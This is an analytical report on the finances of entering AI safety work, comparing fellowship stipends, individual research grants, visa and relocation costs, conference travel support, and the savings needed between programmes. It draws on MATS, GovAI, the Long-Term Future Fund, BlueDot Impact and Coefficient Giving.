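Raising stipends from $15,000 to $19,200 would reduce the number of places by about 6% if every technical fellow used the full computing budget, before counting housing, food or staff. The reduction would be about 10% on the non-technical tracks, and 22% if the budget covered only stipends. Many fellows won't spend the maximum, and some computing may come as donated credits, so the actual reduction for technical fellows is probably somewhat above 6%. Even so, the argument for holding stipends down to fund more people is much weaker for technical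 programmes than it was three years ago.

The formula also treats the budget as fixed, though MATS pointed out that a lower cost per scholar might encourage donors to give more. When mentors' time is a tighter limit than money, cutting the stipend saves money without adding scholars. In winter 2023–24 money was a limit, and MATS had to admit fewer scholars than its mentors wanted. But 95% of the mentors also said that taking on one more scholar would have slowed their own projects, and k doesn't include that lost progress.

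The higher stipend would have funded 47 people. If the alumni were typical, about seven of those 47 would have turned down the lower one. MATS replaced those seven with the next applicants on its list and added another 16 to 18. It thought the applicants it had narrowly rejected were generally quite talented, so on numbers alone the stipend cut looks worthwhile.

Whether saving money on stipends is worthwhile depends on how much fellows differ in impact. MATS justified its demanding selection process by arguing that most of its impact comes from a few exceptional people, and that it would rather turn away a strong applicant than admit a weak one. If that is right, losing one exceptional researcher could outweigh gaining several good ones, and a programme should be reluctant to save money in a way that puts off people with well-paid alternatives. The counterargument is that needing a high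 stipend is not evidence of talent. Someone may need $7,000 a month because of a mortgage or because a technology company pays them a lot, and only the second reason is even loosely connected with research ability. No one has published data on whether fellows who need higher stipends do better work.

Pivotal and IAPS both pay senior fellows a third more than other fellows, which is cheaper than raising every stipend and helps offset the salary an experienced person gives up. Junior fellows get the lower rate even if they have children or no savings. GovAI goes a little further in Washington, where it says it may be able to make accommodations for people who find the pay a barrier. They must write to a named member of staff with a CV and an explanation of what they need.

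## Grants that pay individuals to study or research

People without a fellowship, including those whose fellowship has ended, can ask a funder to pay them directly. A personal grant covers study or research that the applicant proposes, often for three to twelve months. Some of these grants pay as much as a fellowship stipend, but grantees have to arrange for themselves much of what a job would provide.

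### From application to payment

Applicants write a plan and request a specific sum. Coefficient Giving asks for a proposal and a personal statement of up to 250 words each, half a page of budget, a CV and any university transcripts. BlueDot Impact also asks for milestones and samples of work for its Career Transition Grants, and expects the form to take about 45 minutes. Staff then read the application, sometimes consult an outside expert or a referee, and interview some applicants.

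Approved applicants may still wait for the money while the funder confirms their identity and that it can legally pay them. For its smaller Rapid Grants, BlueDot Impact pays a lump sum after the grantee submits a claim and passes any checks. Transfer fees can reduce the amount that arrives. The grantee must submit a short report within 60 days of finishing.

### What a grant lacks beside a job

In *April 2023*, Bergal, Zhang and colleagues (2023) reported on 16 months of grants by the Long-Term Future Fund. In an appendix, Caleb Parikh, director of the fund's parent body EA Funds, wrote that grantees lacked health insurance, an office, operations support and the security of a full-time job. The fund still expected them to work full-time and about as hard as an employee.

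Oliver Habryka, one of the fund's managers, thought that self-employed people should earn about 20 to 40% more than employees to make up for health insurance, payroll taxes and administration. By that rule of thumb, a grant of $60,000 a year is worth the same as a salary of $43,000 to $50,000. Habryka published no calculation behind it. The right figure surely varies by person and country, since health insurance costs an American parent far more than it costs a British graduate who uses the National Health Service.

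Grantees are also responsible for working out and paying any tax they owe. BlueDot Impact describes its Career Transition Grants as neither a salary nor a contract for services. As a British organisation, it issues no American tax forms, and it tells grantees to consult a tax adviser in their own country. Someone who budgets the whole grant for rent and food could later face a tax bill they can't pay.

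Grants also end sooner than most jobs. *May 2023 to March 2024* (Zhang, Parikh and colleagues, 2024) describes one researcher whom the Long-Term Future Fund had supported for two years with $40,000 every six months, or $80,000 a year. During those two years the fund raised its standard for approval several times as its money ran short, then lowered it when donations recovered. Its acceptance rate fell from 37.4% in the earlier report to 19.3% in the later one. A grantee who did equally good work throughout could therefore have won a renewal at one point and been refused one at another.

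JJ Hepburn ran AI Safety Support, which once paid MATS's stipends. Hepburn knew someone whose funding was not renewed after a year, and compared this to being fired without severance by a manager you have never met.

### The Long-Term Future Fund's 70% rule

The Long-Term Future Fund announced its closure in 2026, but its pay policy is still worth studying because the fund published both its reasoning and a long list of grants to compare with that reasoning.

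The fund often aimed to pay about 70% of what a grantee would earn in industry, especially if the grantee was new and unproven. A manager estimated the salary for similar work where the grantee planned to live and compared 70% of it with the amount requested. If the two were close, the fund paid the requested amount. If they were far apart, the manager considered changing the amount based on the applicant's track record and other factors. Parikh said managers were more likely to cut a request that looked too high than to raise one that looked too low.

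Parikh and Habryka gave reasons for the rule besides saving money. Many grantees could take well-paid jobs in technology or finance, and Parikh thought a few could earn over $400,000 a year doing similar research at AI labs. Habryka wanted stipends high enough that the best people wouldn't all go into industry. A known percentage also let applicants work out a reasonable request without long negotiations. Both men also wanted to discourage people they called grifters, who would apply because they expected little supervision and thought they could get away with little visible progress.

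Taking 70% of an industry salary is a sacrifice only for someone who could get the industry job. For an applicant whose prospects the manager has overestimated, it may be a raise. The rule therefore deters people with good alternatives more than people without them, and the second group probably contains more of the applicants Habryka worried about. BlueDot Impact addresses the same risk by supervising its career grantees, who send weekly updates on what they have produced and check in regularly with staff.

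Habryka's two principles also have opposite effects on pay. If a self-employed person needs 1.2 to 1.4 times an employee's pay to be equally well off, then a grant of 70% of an industry salary is worth only 50 to 58% of that salary. Habryka cited both principles when explaining a $220,000 stipend for a year's work by Alexander Turner, an established alignment researcher. The stipend would be 70% of a $314,000 salary if it included no addition for self-employment, but would correspond to a salary of $224,000 to $262,000 if it did. Habryka didn't show which calculation produced the figure.

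FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange whose founders had been major donors to effective altruist causes, collapsed in November 2022, and many projects could no longer afford their old stipends. In 2023, Habryka already thought it plausible that funders should cut stipends substantially and accept losing some talented people, but remained very uncertain.

### What the rule paid in spring 2023

In March and April 2023, the fund listed five six-month grants to individuals for upskilling, some of them combined with research. The last column of the table shows the industry salary each grant would imply if the managers had followed the rule exactly, calculated by doubling the grant to get a full year and dividing by 0.7.

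| Grant | What it was for | Per month | Implied industry salary |
|---|---|---|---|
| $6,000 | Full-time study and research, and starting a local group in Buenos Aires | $1,000 | $17,000 |
| $14,136 | Mathematics, machine learning and alignment, with some nonprofit projects | $2,356 | $40,000 |
| $14,488 | Study and course fees before joining the British civil service | $2,415 | $41,000 |
| $26,150 | Study and research projects | $4,358 | $75,000 |
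| $50,000 | Self-study and collaboration with researchers | $8,333 | $143,000 |

The largest grant is more than eight times the smallest. All the implied salaries are believable, since an experienced engineer in an expensive city might earn $143,000 and a newcomer in Argentina might earn $17,000. But this is a weak test, because the fund didn't publish its salary estimates or, for most of these grants, a location.

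Two three-month grants from March 2023 are harder to reconcile with the rule. One person received $5,300 to move from PhD-level mathematics into AI safety, which implies an industry salary of about $30,000. Another received $48,000 for upskilling and research on hardware for AI governance, which implies about $274,000. The second grant may have included research costs, but the first still looks very low for a mathematician in any rich country. The first grantee may have lived somewhere cheaper, worked part-time, or asked for too little. The fund's managers were less inclined to correct requests that were too low than requests that were too high.

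Applicants with friends who have received grants know roughly how much to ask for, while people who don't know the field well may request only the bare cost of living and receive only that much.

Even when managers applied the rule exactly, it carried existing pay differences into the grants. Suppose two people in London each want six months to study, and one would earn £50,000 a year in industry and the other £100,000. They get £17,500 and £35,000. If both rent a room for £1,000 a month, the first has £11,500 left before tax and the second has £29,000. Both have given up 30% of their pay, but the second has two and a half times as much to live on and probably had more savings to start with. Managers also had to guess what "similar work" would pay someone who had never done it, and they presumably guessed higher for a former software engineer than for a former teacher.

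Stipend differences between countries are easier to justify. A thousand dollars buys much more in Buenos Aires than in London, and the $50,000 that funded one person could have funded eight at the Argentine rate. A single worldwide stipend would have overpaid some grantees, underpaid others, or both. But wages are only a rough guide to living costs, and a poor one for comparing two people in the same city.

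Individual managers could depart from the rule. The guest manager who replied to the programmer on LessWrong also considered whether an applicant needed the money, including where they lived and whether they had a family. Someone who could earn $300,000 would probably get less than 70%, and someone who could earn $50,000 might get 100% or more. Such exceptions would have narrowed the gaps a lot, but applicants couldn't count on them because the published procedure left them to the manager's judgement.

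### Why the fund closed

The Long-Term Future Fund began in 2017. According to EA Funds, it made more than 820 grants worth just under $35 million, an average of a little over $40,000. It gave out over a third of that money in the 16 months to April 2023.

In the Long-Term Future Fund's *Closing the LTFF, Spending Down Funds, and a New AI Fund*, Parikh gave several reasons for closing the fund. The managers did most of their grantmaking part-time and thought their other work was more valuable. Funders had been scarce in 2017, but several others now made large numbers of grants for technical research and career transitions. Grants to individuals were also among the kinds of grants that took a disproportionate amount of time and created legal risk for the Centre for Effective Altruism, which houses EA Funds. This affected which grants Parikh was willing to consider.

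The managers kept about $2.8 million for existing applicants and other projects, and planned to distribute much of it through Lightcone Commons, a new platform where several donors fund projects together. The platform accepts individuals, expects to pay out $15 million to $25 million in its first round, and plans further rounds about every three months. The remaining $0.9 million seeded a successor, the Transformative AI Fund.

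EA Funds' *Transformative AI Fund* describes a new fund for technical AI safety and governance that also supports forecasting and training for researchers. Individuals can apply at any time, and grants are typically $10,000 to $150,000. But the fund gives priority to starting organisations, because its managers argue that the field already has many fellowships, courses and upskilling grants, and too few organisations to employ the people trained this way.

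So the successor may do less for beginners than its predecessor did. A request like the $6,000 one from Buenos Aires falls below the typical range. The $1 million in seed money would also pay for only about 23 grants at the old fund's average size, whereas the old fund paid out 141 in the 11 months to March 2024. But EA Funds hopes to raise much more, and a full-time team should process applications better than part-time managers did.

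### Present terms at BlueDot Impact and Coefficient Giving

BlueDot Impact and Coefficient Giving both pay people to study, but on different terms. BlueDot's *Grants* lists $5.3 million in Career Transition Grants, about $63,000 per grant, and $4.3 million in Rapid Grants.

| | BlueDot Impact, Career Transition Grants | BlueDot Impact, Rapid Grants | Coefficient Giving, career development and transition funding |
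|---|---|---|---|
| Size | $20,000 to $200,000 | Up to $20,000 | No published range |
| Decision | About 2 weeks | About 5 days | Usually within 6 weeks |
| Full-time work | Required | Not a stated condition | Not required |
| Other income | No full-time or part-time job alongside | No stated rule | Grantee must report it, and the grant may change |
| Money left when the grantee takes a full-time job | Returned | No stated rule | Share for the remaining time returned |
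| Financial need | Not a condition | Not a condition | Applicant should lack equivalent funding elsewhere |
| Degrees | Generally not funded | No stated rule | Funded |

BlueDot Impact's career grants are probably the better option for people who can quit their jobs and have work to show, because decisions come faster. Coefficient Giving is more flexible for people who can't work full-time. It paid Robi Rahman, a chemical engineer finishing a master's degree in data science, for four months of part-time AI study and internships. He later worked at Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress. Another grantee, Cecil Abungu, moved from constitutional law into AI governance on one grant and is using a second to pay for a PhD at Cambridge. He said that without it he would probably have had to take other work to fund the degree.

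Applications to the two funders are not entirely independent. In May 2026, Coefficient Giving announced that it would evaluate these applications jointly with BlueDot Impact for several weeks, though it would still make the final decision. If someone applied to both during that period, the same people may have assessed them twice.

#### Jobs and other income during a grant

Coefficient Giving has the more detailed policy on other income. Its *Educational Scholarship Guidelines*, issued under its former name, Open Philanthropy, give the example of someone with $30,000 for six months of full-time study who takes a job of 20 hours a week for the last two months. By default, the funder extends the grant to seven months so that the person can make up the missed hours. If the person would rather finish on time, they return $5,000, one month's funding.

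Under the same guidelines, a grant is paused for up to six months while the grantee does a paid programme such as a fellowship. Grantees can therefore take up a better opportunity without losing the rest of their grant, but they can't draw both incomes at once to build up savings. By default, they also can't take money from another funder for the same purpose, unless that funder explicitly means to top up the grant.

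Returning unspent money is reasonable, because the funder can then support somebody else. But repaying in proportion to the time left can be difficult for a grantee whose costs came early. For example, a grantee who finds a job two months into a six-month, $30,000 grant owes $20,000. If they spent $5,000 on equipment and a rental deposit at the start, plus $3,500 a month, they have $18,000 left and are $2,000 short. The guidelines allow exceptions, so a grantee in this position should ask for one. BlueDot Impact asks only for "any remaining funds", which seems easier on someone who has already spent the money as agreed.

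#### How much need counts

Neither organisation offers need-based support, meaning money given according to a person's financial circumstances. BlueDot Impact asks applicants what a grant would change, and says that a transition needn't be impossible without it. Starting sooner or working full-time can be enough. People can truthfully give those answers whether they have a year's savings or none.

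Coefficient Giving comes closer to considering need, as it may turn down promising applicants who have secured equivalent support elsewhere. Its published criteria cover other funding and the restrictions attached to it, such as a PhD place that limits a student's choice of topic, but don't mention savings, debts or dependants. Applicants with children can include childcare in their budget, but the criteria don't give them priority over equally promising applicants whose parents would pay their rent.

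The case for ignoring applicants' wealth is that asking about family money is intrusive and slow, the answers are hard to verify, and the funders care mainly about what a grantee will achieve. But some of the money then goes to people who would have studied anyway. BlueDot Impact doesn't publish how many of its grantees would have done so.

### Where people without savings get stuck

#### Spending first and claiming later

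Grants that reimburse costs can exclude people who don't have the money to spend up front. BlueDot Impact's Rapid Grants used to work this way, although they were meant for people who couldn't otherwise afford their projects. Under BlueDot's terms for its course participants, people got approval, spent their own money and then claimed it back. BlueDot expected most grants to fall between £50 and £1,000, and it typically didn't pay for people's time, meals or childcare. It processed most claims within five working days, which would hardly matter to someone with a credit card, but a person with £80 in the bank and no credit couldn't have started a £600 experiment, even with written approval.

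BlueDot Impact's first 77 grants in that programme came to a little over $50,000, or about $650 each. It then raised the limit to $10,000, and has since doubled it to $20,000 and started covering living costs. Grantees still have to submit a claim before they are paid, and the acceptance email gives the timing. Applicants who are short of cash may want to check whether they have to spend anything before the money arrives.

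#### Waiting for a decision

Waiting for an answer costs little for applicants who still have a salary, but it is expensive for those who have already left a job or finished a fellowship. If they spend $2,000 a month on living expenses, BlueDot Impact's two-week wait would cost them about $900, and Coefficient Giving's six-week wait about $2,800.

Average response times can also hide long waits. When Asya Bergal stepped down as chair of the Long-Term Future Fund, she reported in *Reflections on my time on the Long-Term Future Fund* (2023) that the median response took 29 days and the mean took 54. If half of the applicants heard within 29 days, the other half would have waited at least 79 days on average, though this is approximate because the median covered 16 months and the mean covered the fund's whole history. Bergal blamed the delays largely on a jump in applications and on managers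 who worked only a few hours a week, and said the fund couldn't reliably meet urgent deadlines.

Applicants wait first for a decision and then for payment. In early 2025 the Long-Term Future Fund tried fixed rounds, with applications due by 15 February, answers by 31 March and most payments by 30 April. A person who applied on the last day might have waited 74 days for the money, during which living costs of $2,000 a month would come to about $4,900. Later that year, EA Funds stopped processing grants for two months while it changed its legal home. Managers kept evaluating applications, but nobody who applied after 9 May could be paid before August. After the pause, EA Funds gave priority to registered charities and told individuals to allow extra time.

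JJ Hepburn argued that uncertainty hurts applicants more than slowness does. In Hepburn's view, an applicant who expects an answer in 30 days and gets it in 35 is worse off than one who expects it in 90 and gets it in 85, because only the second can plan. Hepburn ran out of funding while waiting for a decision, lost sleep over it, and gave up on the project before any answer could help. Several other grantees told Hepburn that similar experiences had led them to stop applying or leave the field. They got in touch after Hepburn announced that AI Safety Support was closing, so their experiences were mostly bad, and Hepburn acknowledged hearing more such stories since the announcement.

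Hepburn proposed fixed rounds with a hard deadline for decisions. Someone involved in the fund's grantmaking objected that some of the most valuable grants need an answer very quickly, and that a single deadline delays the easy cases and forces the fund to reject the difficult ones. Each approach probably suits different applicants, since a fast answer helps someone with an unexpected opening next month and a firm date helps someone deciding whether to sign another year's lease. The Transformative AI Fund has promised speed and reliability but has so far declined to give a specific decision time, and it warns of longer waits in its first months.

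#### Living in a country the funder can't pay

BlueDot Impact can't send any of its grants to 23 countries and territories. Most are under sanctions or in conflict, but the list also includes India and China, which together have about a third of the world's people. BlueDot Impact doesn't explain why India is on the list. India isn't under British sanctions, so the obstacle is more likely to be a banking or legal one. The restriction is on where the money goes, so an Indian citizen with a bank account in London may be able to receive a grant. BlueDot Impact asks anyone who is unsure to get in touch before applying.

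Coefficient Giving accepts applicants from any country, so a student in Bangalore can still seek support there, but they lose the five-day decision and the programme best suited to a request for a few thousand dollars. This is also a poor result for the funders, because a few thousand dollars can pay for months of full-time study where living costs are low, as the $6,000 grant in Buenos Aires did. In London, the same sum might last one person a single season.

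## Costs of moving, visas and travel

A few thousand dollars can pay for months of study in Bangalore or Buenos Aires, but most of the full-time programmes that follow are in the San Francisco Bay Area or London. Anyone who lives elsewhere has to pay for travel and local living costs, and often for a home they aren't using. Much of this is due before the first stipend payment.

### What a three-month move costs

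Visa fees are usually the first cost. MATS brings foreign fellows to Berkeley on the J-1, a US visa for exchange visitors. An applicant pays $185 for the visa application and a separate fee for the government's database of foreign students and visitors, which has been $220 for most J-1 visitors since 2019. A new $250 charge is due when a consulate issues the visa. According to Boston University's *Visa Integrity Fee* (2026), some consulates had begun collecting it by May. An undated notice, Columbia University's *Visa Integrity Fee Introduced Under Budget Law*, describes it as not yet payable, so the rollout has probably been uneven and applicants should budget for it.

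The visa costs $655 with all three charges. A spouse or child pays $435, because dependants don't pay the database fee, so a couple with one child would need $1,525. The law allows refunds of the $250 charge to visitors who keep to the conditions of their visa, but Boston University says the government hasn't settled how visitors can claim them.

J-1 visitors and any family members who come with them also need health insurance for the whole stay. UC Santa Cruz lists the minimum cover as $100,000 per illness, $50,000 for medical evacuation and $25,000 for returning a body home, with a deductible of no more than $500.

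Britain charges people on longer visas in advance for the National Health Service. Since 2024 this health surcharge has been £1,035 a year for most adults and £776 for people on the Youth Mobility route. Lewis Silkin's *UK immigration, nationality and passport fee rises from 8 April 2026* (2026) reports no change this year. People who apply from abroad for a visa of six months or less don't pay it. The table adds the surcharge to the application fees that the Home Office (2026) set in April.

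| British route | Application | Health surcharge | Total | Who can use it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Temporary Work, 3 months | £340 | None | £340 | People with a sponsoring host |
| Global Talent, 1 year | £766 | £1,035 | £1,801 | People with an endorsement or major prize in their field |
| Youth Mobility, 2 years | £340 | £1,552 | £1,892 | Young adults from certain countries |
| High Potential Individual, 2 years | £880 | £2,070 | £2,950 | Recent graduates of highly ranked foreign universities |

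*EA Cam goes to San Fran*, a conference trip notice from the student group EA Cambridge, put the air fare from Britain to San Francisco at about £600 in January.

A rental deposit is often larger than the travel fare. English law generally caps it at five weeks' rent, which is £1,154 on a £1,000-a-month room, and landlords usually want the first month's rent too. A newcomer to London could therefore need over £2,100 before moving in. For a $1,500-a-month room in Berkeley, a deposit of one month's rent plus the first month in advance comes to $3,000. Tenants normally get the deposit back, but only after they leave.

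Participants also face costs at home. Few tenants can end a lease for a twelve-week programme, and not all can sublet, so some keep paying rent while they are away. Parents either pay for extra childcare or rely on a partner, who may have to work fewer hours. If the family moves too, a partner on a J-1 dependant's visa has to apply separately for permission to work, and approval may take longer than the programme lasts.

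The table shows who bears each of these costs in three fellowships.

| Cost | MATS, Berkeley | GovAI, London | Anthropic, Berkeley or London |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visa | J-1 covered | GovAI sponsors the visa | Fellow needs their own permission to work |
| Flights | Covered | Travel support | None listed |
| Room and deposit | Free housing | Fellow pays | Fellow pays |
| Rent at home | Fellow pays | Fellow pays | Fellow pays |
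| Childcare or a partner's lost income | Fellow pays | Fellow pays | Fellow pays |

Suppose a GovAI fellow from abroad pays £340 for the visa and £3,000 for a room in London, and owes £800 a month on a flat at home. About £6,260 of the £12,000 salary is left before tax, or £520 a week, which is comfortable for one person. If the fellow has a child, and a partner gives up £2,000 a month of earnings to look after them, only £260 is left for the twelve weeks. In Berkeley, a MATS fellow who owes $1,000 a month at home and whose partner gives up $2,500 a month would have $8,700 of the $19,200 stipend left after covering both.

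### Delays and conditions that add to the cost

MATS sends offers in early to mid-November for a programme that starts on 19 January, which gives foreign fellows nine to eleven weeks to get a visa. Berkeley Lab, a national laboratory that hosts many foreign scientists, allows a month for J-1 paperwork and then from a week to several months for the visa. If the MATS paperwork also takes a month, a fellow has five to seven weeks left to get the visa itself, including the Christmas period. A fellow who resigns from a job in November could then miss the start of the programme.

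The J-1 also limits how a fellow can save money. MATS lets some exceptional candidates work half-time, but says that people who need a J-1 can't do this in Berkeley and would have to take part remotely or from Britain. According to Berkeley Lab, J-1 visitors may stay for 30 days after their programme ends but can't work. A fellow without an extension would have to pay for that month's stay without earning anything in the United States.

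Visa applicants must also convince a consular officer that they intend to go home, as SLMath (2023), a mathematics institute in Berkeley, warns its visitors. A job or lease at home can help show this, so people who give up both to save money may weaken their application.

GovAI tells successful applicants who need a visa to remain for some time in the country where they applied while officials process it. It plans to give decisions in October for a January start, so its fellows have a few weeks longer between decision and start than MATS's do.

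### Permission to work as a financial filter

MATS and Anthropic both host fellows in Berkeley and London, but they treat foreign fellows very differently. MATS arranges a J-1 visa for anyone who needs one to come to Berkeley. It used to tell foreign participants to apply for business visitor visas, which don't carry the J-1's database fee but are less clearly suited to a funded twelve-week stay.

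Anthropic doesn't sponsor visas for fellows. They must have or obtain their own full-time work authorisation in the United States, Britain or Canada, and live in that country during the programme, so they can't work remotely from India or Brazil, for example. These rules appeared in the call for the May and July 2026 cohorts and were still in a later copy on the website of Index Ventures, an investment firm, in July. Another cohort should start in January 2027, according to *Apply Today Anthropic Fellows Program*, a notice from USC Viterbi, a Californian engineering school.

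A person without permission to work in Britain who qualifies for one of its visa routes would pay between £1,801 and £2,950. Two weeks of Anthropic's £2,310 weekly stipend would cover even the most expensive route. But the applicant has to find the money before starting, and may not want to spend it before having an offer. Someone who qualifies for none of the routes can't get permission by paying.

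Getting permission to work in the United States without an employer is harder. Foreign graduates of American universities can usually work for a year after their degree, so a foreign student who finishes at USC in December could probably take up the January fellowship. But the degree costs far more than any visa, so this option mainly helps people who have already paid for their degree.

The restriction matters because the fellowship often leads to a job at Anthropic. The company sponsors visas for many of its permanent staff, so a foreign applicant who can get hired directly may face a lower immigration barrier than one who first needs the fellowship to show their ability.

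MATS has a similar gap in London. It can usually offer a place there to a fellow who fails to get an American visa, but it gives no visa support for London. A fellow who also lacks permission to take part in Britain would need MATS to agree to remote participation. A London programme can sponsor short visas, as GovAI does. Mondaq's *UK Visa and Immigration Fee Changes from 8 April 2026* gives the licence fee for a small organisation as £611, which is about £40 each for fifteen fellows. Legal work and record-keeping are probably a bigger deterrent than the fee.

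### Conferences

Conferences are much shorter than fellowships, but people pay for them earlier, often before they have any income from the field. EA Global, run by the Centre for Effective Altruism, is one of the main events where newcomers meet AI safety employers, though it also covers other causes. *David Solar's quick takes* lists the EA Global dates announced so far for 2027 as 19–21 March in San Francisco and 28–30 May in London.

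The Centre for Effective Altruism's *What are EA Global and EAGx Events?* lists the default ticket at $500, but students and people looking for work can ask for a free one. Attendees book their own rooms. A job seeker who needs a visa for San Francisco would spend about $1,835 even with a free ticket, assuming an $800 flight, three nights at $200 each and $435 for the visa. One student in Toronto, who did not have to budget for a visa, wrote in *Where to find EAG funding support* that flights and a room for the Bay Area event cost more than the $1,500 they were comfortable paying.

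A visitor to London pays less in fees. A visa costs £135, and people whose nationality means they don't need one pay £20 for an electronic travel authorisation.

EB5 Insights' *Department of State Establishes $750 Fee for Expedited B1/B2 Visa Interview Appointments* (2026) describes a pilot, running from July to December 2026, that lets business and tourist visa applicants at some US consulates pay $750 for an interview within ten business days. Applicants must still pay the normal fees, and J-1 applicants can't use the service.

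#### Travel support and its limits

The Centre for Effective Altruism's *Travel Support* offers transport and accommodation money to attendees who couldn't come without it. It is meant for people who earn less than $50,000 a year, with exceptions for those with dependants or very insecure work. This is close to need-based support, which the main grant-makers for individuals don't offer. Asking for it doesn't affect admission, but the Centre can't approve every request and tells applicants not to plan on receiving it.

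The regional EAGx conferences set lower limits. EAGxCDMX, held in Mexico City in 2026, capped support at $250 for people from elsewhere in Mexico and $800 for those from the far south of the continent. It paid for two nights' accommodation, and for visa fees only in exceptional cases. Recipients had to claim the money afterwards with receipts, although some could get it in advance. In 2026, SIGecom's academic conference on economics and computing offered grants that could go towards childcare as well as travel.

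The Centre for Effective Altruism doesn't publish how many people ask for travel support or how many get it, so outsiders can't calculate a refusal rate. It reported that travel grants for its 2023 London event came to £110,000, under 6% of a budget of nearly £2 million, while catering cost about £740,000. The Centre has since cut its catering spending heavily. Its *Update on EA Global costs and 2024 CEA events team* says the Centre would consider spending more on travel support if it had more money.

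Attendees used about 98% of the support the Centre approved for EA Global London in 2025, up from 70–75% in the past, according to *A reflection on EA Global London* (2025). This was an improvement because unused approvals tie up money that could have gone to somebody else. The figures don't show how many people the Centre turned down or how many never asked.

Timing can be as much of a problem as the amount. In a comment on the announcement for EA Global London 2025, an applicant explained that they needed to apply for a visa immediately but couldn't travel unless the Centre paid for the flight and room, and they hadn't heard whether it would. The visa fee was then £127, so they had to risk either losing that sum or missing the conference. For San Francisco in 2026, applications closed on 1 February and the last answers went out by 4 February, nine days before the event, which is probably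 too late for anyone who needs a visa.

### Remote work and the value of being there

A remote fellowship would remove most of these costs. The GovAI fellow with a child would save £3,340 on the visa and the London room, and the partner could keep £6,000 of earnings, which together come to more than three-quarters of the salary. Remote places also need no visas or beds, so programmes can offer them to many more people. The Centre for Effective Altruism's online event, EA Connect, was the largest it had ever run, according to *Building sustainable momentum*.

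MATS urges fellows to come in person because it thinks much of the benefit comes from daily contact with other fellows and with researchers nearby. It considers remote participation case by case, particularly for people with family obligations, and mentors have a large say in the decision. The six-to-twelve-month extension is easier to do remotely, though fellows need their mentor's endorsement.

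The best argument for attending in person is that it can help people find work. The 1,596 attendees at the London event in 2025 probably held more than 10,000 meetings, or about a dozen each if every meeting had two people. Most of the talks end up on YouTube, so remote viewers mainly miss the meetings, as the editor who wrote about entering the field in mid-career also argued. One attendee at the 2024 Bay Area event learned about an AI safety fellowship from its research manager there and later won it. Another talked to staff at AI safety organisations, then applied for several jobs and was offered the role of chief operating officer at a small one.

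These stories come from the Centre's own follow-up surveys, which only 5–10% of attendees answer, and people with good news are probably more likely to reply. The Centre also chooses whom to admit, and some of these people might have found the same jobs online. Nobody has compared similar applicants who did and didn't get travel money, although the Centre could do so whenever it has more eligible requests than it can fund.

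By a rough calculation, if a trip costs a funder $1,800 and raises a person's chance of a job by one percentage point, each extra job costs $180,000. At ten points, it costs $18,000. BlueDot Impact's career grants average about $63,000. Even if every grant led to a job the person wouldn't otherwise have had, a trip that raised the chance by about three points would cost less per extra job. An effect of that size seems plausible for someone who already has work to show but knows nobody in the field. It is less likely for a beginner with nothing yet to discuss, who would probably do better to spend the money on a month of study.

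Short visits may provide much of the benefit of moving at a fraction of the price. MARS participants spend only one week together in Cambridge, and IAPS fellows can work remotely after their two-week opening event. Parents can arrange two weeks of childcare more easily than twelve, and nobody has to rent a second home. But even a short visit can require a visa, and a fellow who goes home after two weeks will miss chance meetings during the other ten.

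## Gaps between programmes and the savings needed to cover them

Stipends, grants and free housing each cover a set number of weeks. Between these periods, people live on savings, a partner's wage or whatever work they can find. The gaps arise because programmes have few places and take applications only a few times a year, and because many end before participants have found a job.

### The odds of winning a place

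MATS accepted 63 of its 429 applicants (15%) for winter 2023–24. For summer 2026 it made offers to 126 of 2,203 applicants (5.7%), so applications had grown fivefold while places had only doubled. The newer figures come from MATS's *How many applicants made it to each stage?*, an unsigned analysis on a separate website, and are consistent with the cohort size of 120 given on the *Summer 2026* page of MATS's own site. Pivotal usually accepts about 3% of applicants.

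One person's chance of a place can differ from these base rates. In 2023–24, individual mentors accepted between 2.6% and 33% of their applicants. In summer 2026, about one in six of the 804 people who reached the final stage got an offer. According to MATS's *Do returning applicants do better than first-timers?*, mentors chose 15.2% of returning applicants for an offer or the waiting list, compared with 6.2% of first-timers. Reapplying probably didn't cause all of this difference, since people who came close the first time had more reason to try again.

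MATS scores applicants on research, technical and soft skills, but the scores are only a rough guide to who gets chosen. In MATS's *How does composite percentile predict outcomes in detail?*, mentors chose 38% of the top-scoring tenth of final-stage empirical applicants, 19% of the bottom tenth and under 2% of the fourth tenth from the bottom. These figures don't match the analysis's conclusion that low scorers have almost no chance. In another analysis, MATS (2026) found that application information explained 8% to 34% of the variation in mentors' later ratings of fellows, depending on the cohort. Only admitted fellows get ratings, which weakens the relationship, but a single rejection is still probably weak evidence of how good a researcher an applicant would be.

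A programme's overall acceptance rate can mislead applicants about their own chances. Suppose 100 people apply, of whom ten have a 40% chance each and ninety have a 1% chance each. About five get in, so the acceptance rate is about 5%. Now suppose they all apply to five such programmes and the decisions are independent, which real ones aren't. Applicants who took the acceptance rate as their own chance would expect about a 22% chance of at least one offer. The actual chance would be 92% for the ten strong applicants and 5% for the others. A strong applicant could plan savings around one or two rounds, while one of the others could spend a year's savings and still have no offer.

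Most rejected applicants don't know whether they narrowly missed a place or were never close, and rejection letters often don't help. *How to properly reject AI safety fellowship applicants*, a 2026 post on the EA Forum, collected letters from 20 organisations and found that almost all told the applicant to reapply. Many organisations send the same letter to both groups. Telling applicants how close they came would help them decide whether another unpaid round is worth the money, and would save some of those who were never close from paying for it.

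### Months between deadlines

Applicants also have to wait for a programme to start. The table uses the dates of MATS's summer 2026, autumn and winter 2027 programmes and Pivotal's summer round.

| Programme | Applications closed | Programme starts | Wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATS, summer 2026 | 18 January | June | At least 19 weeks |
| MATS, autumn 2026 | 7 June | 28 September | 16 weeks |
| MATS, winter 2027 | 6 September | 19 January | 19 weeks |
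| Pivotal, summer 2026 | 3 May | 29 June | 8 weeks |

MATS sent its summer decisions between mid-March and early April. An applicant it rejected could apply again by 7 June and start in late September, about six months after the rejection. Someone spending $2,000 a month with no other income would need $12,000 in savings to cover that wait. The wait used to be longer, because MATS only began running three cohorts a year in 2026.

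Applications also take time. In *2026 Winter AI Safety Fellowship Application Experiences Results*, the pseudonymous applicant yeedrag (2025) recorded spending 22 hours on MATS and 17.5 on Astra, about one working week in total, and received an offer from Astra. Most rejected applicants spend far less, since MATS's first form takes one or two hours and the long tests come later. Pivotal has shortened its form to under an hour, plus 15 to 30 minutes per mentor, because it recognised that the time needed to apply is a burden. The MATS Residency pays for the work tests it sets some shortlisted candidates.

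### What happens when a fellowship ends

Scholars in MATS's winter 2023–24 programme reported fewer obstacles to a career in AI safety at the end than at the start. Finding mentors and collaborators had become much less of a problem, but funding had become more of one. One likely reason is that MATS at the time considered whether scholars had secured their own funding, usually a grant from the Long-Term Future Fund or Open Philanthropy, when selecting for its extension. After ten weeks on a stipend, scholars therefore had to find a second funder before they could continue.

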